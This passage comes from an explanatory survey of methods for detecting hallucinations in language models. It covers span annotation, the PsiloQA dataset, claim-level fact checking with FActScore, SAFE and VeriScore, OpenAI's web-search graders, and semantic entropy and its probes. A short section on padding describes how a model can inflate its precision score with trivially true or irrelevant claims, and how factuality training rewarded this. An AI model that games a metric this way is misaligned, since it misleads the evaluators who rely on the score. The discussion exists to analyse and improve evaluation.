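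Its rise from 0.410 to 0.750 is also less impressive than it looks, because a mark fits more easily inside a wider reference, so some increase was almost guaranteed. The union is especially easy to fit inside, since a single annotator who marks a whole sentence adds all of it to the reference.

Containment helps only when one mark contains the other, and nearly four fifths of the differing pairs weren't nested this way. Where marks overlapped but neither contained the other, the average Span Coverage F1 was 0.347. Where they had no characters in common, as with "Chemistry" and "1903 with her husband", it was zero. To give credit for both readings of that sentence, a benchmark would have to list the alternative repairs, or keep the annotators' marks separate and compare a detector's output with each one.

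Another option is to ask annotators to correct the text. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people rewrite Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers until they were correct, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts, while software recorded the edits. These annotators found more errors than people who marked spans, and agreed more with each other. Rewriting may help because a person has to decide what is wrong with a word before correcting it. The edits also record which repair the annotator had in mind, though other repairs may still be possible.

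### Errors elicited by withholding the context (PsiloQA)

Eleven annotators per answer is far too many for a large training set. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built one without human annotators. They got models to make mistakes and had another model mark them. Their dataset, PsiloQA, covers the same 14 languages as Mu-SHROOM. They made it in four steps.

1. GPT-4o reads a passage from Wikipedia and writes three questions of varying difficulty, each with a reference answer.
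2. Other models answer the questions without seeing the passage. They have to rely on what they remember, and often get it wrong.
3. GPT-4o receives the passage, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It copies out the model's answer with tags around the words that conflict with the evidence. The prompt tells it to mark individual words where possible and not the whole answer.
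4. Filters remove answers with faulty tags, refusals to answer, and questions that are subjective or make no sense without the passage. This took out 6,575 examples.

Suppose the passage says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, and the question is "In which year was Marie Curie born?" A model without the passage answers "Marie Curie was born in 1869." GPT-4o compares this with the reference answer and tags "1869".

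The reference answer also narrows the choice of boundaries, because GPT-4o can compare the sentence with one correct answer instead of looking for every way to make it true.

PsiloQA's training set has 63,792 examples from 24 models. Labelling with GPT-4o cost an estimated $535, while Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000. They describe PsiloQA as more than 17 times cheaper, but by their own figures it is about 6 times cheaper in total and about 70 times cheaper per training example.

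To check the labels, three people with master's degrees marked 100 English examples, following the same general instructions. Their marks had an average IoU of 0.768 with one another, and GPT-4o's had an IoU of 0.710 with the union of the three people's marks. GPT-4o therefore came close to human agreement, at least in English and when given the correct answer. The check provides little evidence about the other 13 languages, and GPT-4o is probably weaker in some of them.

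### What detectors learn from PsiloQA

The best detector that Rykov and colleagues trained on this data was mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters. It reached an IoU of 0.71 on English test examples from PsiloQA. LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, got 0.43, and the much larger Qwen2.5-32B got 0.40 with three worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test examples, so mmBERT could have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's labelling.

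The baseline for these scores is high. Three methods based on the generating model's uncertainty had the same English IoU, 0.4569, and the same Finnish IoU, 0.5313, most likely because the best threshold for each method flagged every character. If so, a detector that marks everything beats both LettuceDetect and Qwen on the English examples, because errors take up so much of the text.

A fairer test is whether the training carries over to human labels. The table compares mmBERT's IoU after training on RAGTruth's questions and answers, on the English part of PsiloQA, and on both.

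| Test data | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| HalluEntity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FAVABench | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On Mu-SHROOM, the detector trained on PsiloQA did about as well as the typical annotator in Belikova and Rykov's comparison. But Mu-SHROOM is the test most similar to PsiloQA, whose answering models were taken from it. The advantage over training on RAGTruth was small on HalluEntity's biographies and absent on FAVABench. PsiloQA also had nearly 23,000 English training examples, compared with RAGTruth's 5,034, so even the large gain on Mu-SHROOM may come more from the number of examples than from how the errors arose.

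Training on all 14 languages together usually worked better than training on each separately. It raised the IoU from 0.38 to 0.64 on Mu-SHROOM's German answers and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the Arabic ones, but lowered the IoU from 0.62 to 0.52 on the Finnish ones. PsiloQA has only about 1,500 examples in German and 2,000 to 2,500 in Arabic, so these languages could benefit most from training on the others.

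Finding the exact start of an error remains difficult. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to sort tokens into those that begin a false span, those that continue one, and the rest. On PsiloQA-style answers from SmolLM2, a small open model, a simple probe had a lower F1 for first tokens than for later ones (0.35 versus 0.49) but a higher AUC (0.90 versus 0.72). The probe ranked first tokens well, but they made up just 2.4% of the text, so even a modest rate of false alarms was enough to outnumber the correct flags. The higher AUC for first tokens fits Snel and Oh's finding on RAGTruth that the first token of an error stands out more than those after it.

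### How elicitation changes the errors

Rykov and colleagues listed PsiloQA's errors as natural. A year later, two of them, Belikova and Rykov, called the dataset "semi-natural" and warned that such data contain too many of the failures that the arranged conditions provoke. The newer description is more accurate, because the missing passage affects which errors the models can make.

A model that lacks a fact tends to guess a name, a date or a place. The models in PsiloQA answered without a source document, so they couldn't misread one. The dataset therefore has no counterpart to the RAGTruth response that contradicted a restaurant's listing by stating that it took reservations, or to a summary that attributes one person's actions to another. PsiloQA's questions also have definite answers, and most of the marked spans are shorter than five words. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that some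 types of error may be scarce and that the data include no summaries or conversations.

Errors are also much denser than in ordinary use. In Gupta and Buscaldi's PsiloQA test data from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59% of tokens were in false spans. In their RAGTruth sample, where Mistral 7B had passages to answer from, the figure was under 6%. TinyLlama is a much weaker model, so the lack of passages explains only part of the difference, but training on such dense errors is probably one reason the detector over-flags other data. The filter that removed refusals adds to the problem, because an answer such as "I don't know" has nothing to flag.

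## Claims checked by web search (SAFE)

GPT-4o could mark the errors in PsiloQA because every question came with a reference answer. A request such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" has no single correct answer to compare the response with. To check open-ended text, a detector has to split the response into claims and find evidence for or against each one.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia (FActScore)

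In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into claims, called *atomic facts*, and annotators corrected the result. Other annotators labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. Labels on whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

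A response's score is its *factual precision*, the share of its facts that the source supports:

precision = supported facts / all facts

A model's FActScore is its average precision over all responses except refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before writing, 71.5%. Excluding irrelevant facts, which count against a model here, would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85%.

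A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model that wrote it, and human annotation cost $4 per biography. The team therefore built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and uses a language model to check whether the fact is true. For each model that wrote biographies, the best variant came within two percentage points of the score from human annotation.

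That accuracy applies to averages, not single facts. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a small Llama-based judge did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its averages could come out too high. The Llama judge made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the average but would still be a problem for a detector that has to find the false claims.

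### One sentence through SAFE

In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses Google Search instead of a single Wikipedia page and so can check text on any subject that the web covers. Researchers still use it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses it with GPT-5.4 to check summaries.

Suppose someone asks "Who was Marie Curie?" and the response includes the sentence "She was born in 1869 in Warsaw, a city on the Vistula."

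1. A language model splits the sentence into three claims: "She was born in 1869", "She was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw is on the Vistula". The instructions for this step are almost the same as FActScore's.
2. The model rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, so "She" becomes "Marie Curie". FActScore doesn't need this step because it checks every claim against the article about the person, but a search for "She was born in 1869" would be useless.
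3. The model decides whether each claim is relevant to the question. It drops the claim about the Vistula, which then counts neither for nor against the response.
4. For each remaining claim, the model sends queries to Google, such as "Marie Curie date of birth", and reasons about the results.
5. The model gives a verdict. The results give 1867 as the year of birth and Warsaw as the place, so the first claim is not supported and the second is.

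The sentence's precision is 1/2. Under FActScore's human labels it would be 1/3, because the irrelevant claim would stay in the total.

### F1 at K

Precision alone rewards a model for writing very little. DeepMind therefore combined it with a measure of quantity. If S is the number of supported claims in a response and T is the number of claims checked, then

P = S / T

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

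K is the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough. R_K, known as recall, doesn't measure whether a response covers the important facts, since any K supported claims give a full score. The table shows scores for three imaginary responses at two values of K.

| Response | Supported | Checked | Precision | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
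| Medium | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Long | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Each of the three responses scores best in one of the last three columns. The choice of K also matters in practice. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a successor to SAFE that sets K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models under test. On one set of short questions, where K was 4, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims had support, compared with 72.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku still scored higher, partly because it made 5.5 claims per response and GPT-4o made 3.4.

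A median also depends on which models are tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the set of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 even when the responses were identical.

### Agreement with annotators, and cost

DeepMind tested SAFE on the biographies that Min and colleagues had annotated. VentureBeat reported that SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right in 76.

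If SAFE and the annotators were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators at most 79%. This assumption is generous, because RAGTruth's annotators often missed the same errors as each other. The comparison also favoured SAFE, because the annotators had judged each fact against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web. A true fact that Wikipedia doesn't mention would count as an annotator's mistake.

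DeepMind called this performance "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The annotators were freelancers earning $15 to $25 an hour, which isn't especially low pay, but the study didn't compare SAFE with professional fact-checkers.

SAFE cost roughly $0.20 per response, about a twentieth as much as the annotators. The price depends heavily on the checking model. When Song and colleagues ran their own method with OpenAI's best models of the time, 400 responses cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. They then trained small open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, in which one trained model extracts and checks the claims together.

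### Splitting changes the score

How finely a text is split affects its precision. Suppose a response says that Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist and gives a wrong birth year. If the description of her counts as one claim, precision is 1/2. Splitting it into "Curie was a person", "Curie was a physicist" and "Curie was born in Poland" raises precision to 3/4. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that FActScore changes with the splitting method, and that a method that gives higher scores doesn't necessarily split the text better.

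SAFE tends to split text into too many claims. Song and colleagues got four overlapping claims from one description of Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number" and the opinion "I am 1000% better".

VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to check against a reliable source. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. It found 0.03 such claims per sentence in stories written by GPT-4, compared with 2.3 in continuations of non-fiction books. It also reads up to three sentences before each sentence and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims, without a separate rewriting step.

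Three annotators compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts, and chose VeriScore's in 93% of their 360 judgements. This figure somewhat overstates the difference, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The check can remove trivial claims, but it is unreliable. In a test on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

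VeriScore also splits responses into claims inconsistently. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Some statements also lose their meaning when split. One response included the claim that winning a karate championship had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing whether the victory strengthened the reputation. VeriScore keeps such claims whole, which makes them longer and harder to verify.

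### Rewritten claims and their place in the text

A verdict applies to the rewritten claim, not the model's original words, and rewriting can add information. If "She was born in Warsaw" becomes "Marie Curie, who was born in 1869, was born in Warsaw", the checker will reject it because of the year, and an editor may wrongly change the city. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives this as a reason to add only as much context as a claim needs. With too little context, however, a search may find a different person with the same name.

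Even a well-rewritten claim doesn't determine which words to mark in the original text, and there may be several choices, as with Curie's chemistry prize. To train a probe on search-verified labels, one must first match each label to words in that text.

### Weak evidence and missing evidence

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and reads the titles and short extracts, or snippets, of up to ten results. Annotators who read the same results for 320 claims from language models reached these verdicts:

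| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore combines the last two rows into one label, "unsupported". Only 9 of the 144 claims in that group, or about 6%, contradicted the evidence. The search results were inconclusive for the rest, so a detector that reports all 144 as false is calling 135 claims false without enough evidence.

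Many of the search results were uninformative. Even the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 36% of the time, and the tenth did so 13% of the time. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period.

Song and colleagues found that reading whole pages instead of search snippets helped little. They opened the pages behind the snippets for 15 inconclusive claims. One page confirmed a claim, in a notice at the bottom that Google maintains the software Angular. Two claims were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 found only a weak contradiction of one. Longer extracts may help more on other kinds of claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a later system, FaStFact, that uses long passages from documents to make up for weak snippets.

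The results also depend on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of models changed. Passages from the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Min and colleagues had seen the same problem in PerplexityAI's biographies. Of 30 facts labelled unsupported, seven were missing from Wikipedia, and they thought it would have mentioned them if they were true. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which Wikipedia could easily have left out even if it were true.

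Sources can also be wrong or out of date. In one of the 30 cases, Wikipedia's text credited a film with several awards, but its table showed only one. An old article that names a former head of government may lead a checker to reject a correct claim about the current one. It is unclear how often this happens.

### Wrong verdicts on good evidence

The model can reach the wrong verdict even when the search has found the decisive passage. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that a second search is wasted in such cases. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 794 examples of these mistakes to train their own checker. They include claims the model accepted despite sufficient evidence against them and claims it rejected despite sufficient evidence for them.

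Their checker, EAVer, groups claims about the same subject and searches only when it isn't confident about a group. It then writes a short note on the search results, which it can use to check every claim in the group. For the Curie sentence, one search could settle both the year and the city. The table compares EAVer with earlier systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of responses with human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

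| Checker | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 0.62 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 0.65 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 0.61 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42% | 0.72 |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3 | 36% | 0.74 |

SAFE used the most searches but accepted the most unsupported claims, which is hard to reconcile with its apparent accuracy in DeepMind's test. The biographies in that test may have been easier to check. The scores in the table also cover only claims whose wording closely matches a claim on the annotators' list, so they leave out many of the claims judged by a checker that splits text differently. Even so, a recent model working from memory outscored every older system that searched, so more searching doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

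VeriScore was too lenient in Zheng and colleagues' test but too strict in one by Amatya and colleagues. Two of the latter researchers independently judged 300 claims, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The two tests used different texts and labels, so we can't assume that a checker's bias on one set of claims will carry over to another.

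### Padding with trivial truths

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are certain to be true. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human." ten times and gets a perfect score. F1@K doesn't solve this, because the repetitions also count towards K. *Core* instead counts only claims that are informative and not repeated. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that take each claim's importance into account.

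Padding is a greater risk when developers use these scores to train models. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality. For each method that produced long biographies, about two fifths of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. One method's reward rose with the number of such claims. But the original model also padded its answers, so retraining didn't introduce the padding.

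When a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests. The real effect is probably smaller, because the filter also removed relevant claims. Where the two human judges agreed, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. SAFE's relevance check made the same mistake.

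### Search-equipped graders at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a similar method to measure how often its own models are wrong. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access graded responses to requests representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The numbers below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
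|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column helps show whether a model became more accurate just by saying less. GPT-5 main made fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, which may explain part of the fall in responses with a major error but doesn't explain the lower error rate per claim.

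OpenAI also tested the models on public sets of questions, including those from FActScore, and published the grader's instructions. The o3 model first lists the relevant claims in a response. It then checks them in groups of ten, with up to three searches per claim, and marks each as true, false or unsure. Several of the instructions address the weaknesses of earlier systems:

- The list includes a repeated claim only once, which limits padding.
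- The grader sees the original response as well as the claims. If the evidence contradicts a rewritten claim but not the response, it isn't counted as an error.
- "Unsure" gives the grader an alternative to calling a claim false when the evidence is inconclusive.

However, the relevance rule is loose. A claim counts as relevant if its subject is related to any subject in the request, so "Biden is a human" would pass.

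OpenAI validated the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations by having people judge the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than people did. This suggests good recall, but OpenAI did not report how often the grader flagged correct claims.

The 75% is also hard to interpret. If 10% of the claims in this check were wrong, roughly as in the table, two graders who each flagged a random 10% would agree on 82% of claims, so 75% agreement would be worse than chance. The sample probably contained more doubtful claims than that. Without knowing its make-up, we can't tell whether OpenAI's grader matched people better than SAFE did with its 72%.

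A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported results from a grader with web access on three sets of difficult requests: those that depend heavily on facts, those where users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. OpenAI chose the requests to provoke errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people.

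A relative improvement of this kind is only as reliable as the grader. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, a real fall in errors from 5% to 2% will appear as a fall from 6.9% to 4.0%, a relative improvement of 43% instead of 60%. If the newer model's errors are subtler and the grader misses more of them, the improvement will look larger than it is.

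## Disagreement between repeated answers (semantic entropy)

Some methods need neither the outside evidence that SAFE and its successors use nor the labelled errors that detectors such as FAVA learn from. They estimate how uncertain a model was when it wrote an answer, on the assumption that uncertain answers are more often wrong.

### Uncertainty about the next token

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so whichever one the model writes will probably be wrong.

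If pⱼ is the probability of the jth of the J tokens in a sentence, two simple measures of uncertainty are

average = −(1/J) Σ log pⱼ

maximum = the largest value of −log pⱼ in the sentence

Entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At position j, with w standing for each possible token, it is

Hⱼ = −Σ pⱼ(w) log pⱼ(w)

These measures require little extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but companies don't always disclose those probabilities. The measures also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If a model gives "Warsaw" and "the Polish capital" equal probability as Curie's birthplace, the entropy is high even though both answers are right.

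### Comparing a passage with other samples

SelfCheckGPT needs only the text a model generates. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more for the same request at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more random. Another language model checks whether each sample supports each sentence of the original passage. An answer of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the answer is "no" for 14 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other six, a sentence claiming that Curie was born in 1869 scores 0.7.

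Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3, most of them about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so a detector could get high precision by flagging almost anything. A harder test was to find entirely invented sentences, excluding articles that were invented throughout. On this test, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.30 for guessing, 0.39 for GPT-3's own token probabilities and 0.53 for SelfCheckGPT.

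The articles averaged eight sentences, so 20 samples meant 160 comparisons per article. Using only four samples lowered the correlation with human scores for whole articles slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86. SelfCheckGPT judges whole sentences, while *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts.

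### Entropy over meanings

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) separated meaning from wording by calculating entropy over groups of answers that mean the same thing. This method, *semantic entropy*, has four steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Warsaw" alone isn't a statement, but as an answer to "Where was Marie Curie born?" it entails "She was born in Warsaw". The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
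3. Add up the probabilities in each group. The probability of an answer s is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of a group c is p(c) = Σ p(s) over the answers in it. Rescale these sums so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate H = −Σ p(c) log p(c) over the groups.

If the token probabilities are unavailable, p(c) can be the share of answers in the group. Suppose a model answers "In which year was Marie Curie born?" ten times and words every answer differently. The table shows two ways the years might split, with entropy calculated using natural logarithms.

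| | 1867 | 1869 | 1865 | 1870 | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second split | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.28 |

For the first split, H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33. For the second, H = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.28. Entropy over the exact wordings would be log 10 = 2.30 in both cases, so it would not distinguish the two splits.

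Semantic entropy gives one score per question, not one per answer. In the first split, the single answer of 1869 gets the same low score of 0.33 as the nine correct ones. In practice, the model also writes one answer at low temperature, usually its most probable one, and high entropy is a warning that this answer may be wrong.

### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They looked for *confabulations*, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may correctly name the mutation KRAS G12C when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, then wrongly name G12D on the next attempt.

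The experiments used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). The models answered in full sentences, without source passages. GPT-4 decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table shows the AUC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

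| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it other sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The probe might have done better with more data, since each dataset supplied only 400 training questions.

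Some failures came from the grouping step. Llama 2 gave the launch of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

Longer text needs extra steps, because two biographies can differ by covering different events. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three times. The program calculated the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the six questions. This ranked claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each was likely to be true. But it takes 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130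 per biography, and poorly targeted questions were the main source of mistakes.

The entropy also doesn't show whether the original claim is the one that differs from the rest. If the biography says 1869 and all three new answers say 1867, the entropy is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if two new answers agree with the biography and one doesn't. SelfCheckGPT would score these cases very differently because it compares each sample with the original text.

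### Errors that a model repeats

If all ten answers wrongly say that Curie was born in 1869, they form a single group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their definition of confabulation excludes consistent errors that a model learned from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much these errors matter. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's main answer. They tested detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors, each mixed with correct answers. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

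| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between repeated answers and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors. The lower scores follow almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the consistent errors. Repeated answers had to agree, so their entropy was bound to be near zero, while some correct answers varied and had higher entropy. The other detectors don't compare repeated answers, so it is more informative that they also did worse on consistent errors.

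In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made markedly fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. If newer models follow this pattern, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors.

Semantic entropy shows the same weakness on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite knowing the right answer and found that the models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of these cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

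Refusals are a separate problem because, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out, an honest "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their work on biographies by assigning maximum uncertainty when more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

Rewording the question may expose some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from those that persist through every rewording. It calls the persistent ones "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the *Nature* paper.

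A second model can also help. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the second model

They chose λ on separate validation data. On the consistent errors in the table above, this raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85.

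### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Sampling five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation needed for every question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed by 41% on average by using a better statistical estimate of the entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids sampling at the time of use by training a probe in four steps.

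1. The model answers each training question once, and the program records the hidden state of one token at one layer.
2. The model answers the question ten more times at high temperature, and the program calculates the semantic entropy.
3. The program divides the questions into low and high entropy at the threshold that minimises Σ(H − mean of low group)² + Σ(H − mean of high group)², where each sum covers one group.
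4. A simple classifier, logistic regression, learns to predict "low" or "high" from the hidden state.

Training the probe doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so any suitable collection of questions can supply the training data. After training, the probe needs only one answer. It can also work before the model has written anything, using the hidden state of the question's last token, though it is then slightly less accurate.

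The probes predicted whether entropy was high, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.95. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On new datasets, their AUC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than the truth of its answer, which depends on the outside world. The probes still performed worse than semantic entropy itself. Like semantic entropy, they probably miss errors that the model repeats consistently,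 because a question with ten identical wrong answers is labelled "low" in the training data.

### Which answers count as wrong

A method that needs no labels for training still needs them for evaluation. Question datasets provide reference answers, but a person or program has to decide whether a model's answer matches. Many studies used ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. It is an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference.

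Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3. The table shows how this rule can go wrong.

| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 1867 | 1.00 | Correct |
| 1867 | Marie Curie was born in 1867 | 0.29 | Wrong |
| Warsaw, Poland | Kraków, Poland | 0.50 | Correct |

Since most reference answers are a word or two long, the rule penalises long answers whether or not they are true. A detector that scores longer answers higher will then appear to find errors.

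*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-ran several detectors and replaced the ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether each answer was right. The table shows AUCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open. Perplexity here ranks answers by average token probability, and EigenScore compares the hidden states of several answers.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
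| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper gives perplexity's fall as 45.9%, which is a percentage of the lower score; the fall is 31% of the original score. Since guessing scores 0.5, it may be more useful to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while semantic entropy lost about a third. This was one of the worst cases. Averaged over three datasets, semantic entropy fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral but rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

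The new labels were closer to human judgement. On 200 answers checked by three people, chance-corrected agreement with the human verdicts was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods conflicted, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers. The *Nature* results don't depend on ROUGE-L, because GPT-4 labelled the sentence-length answers.

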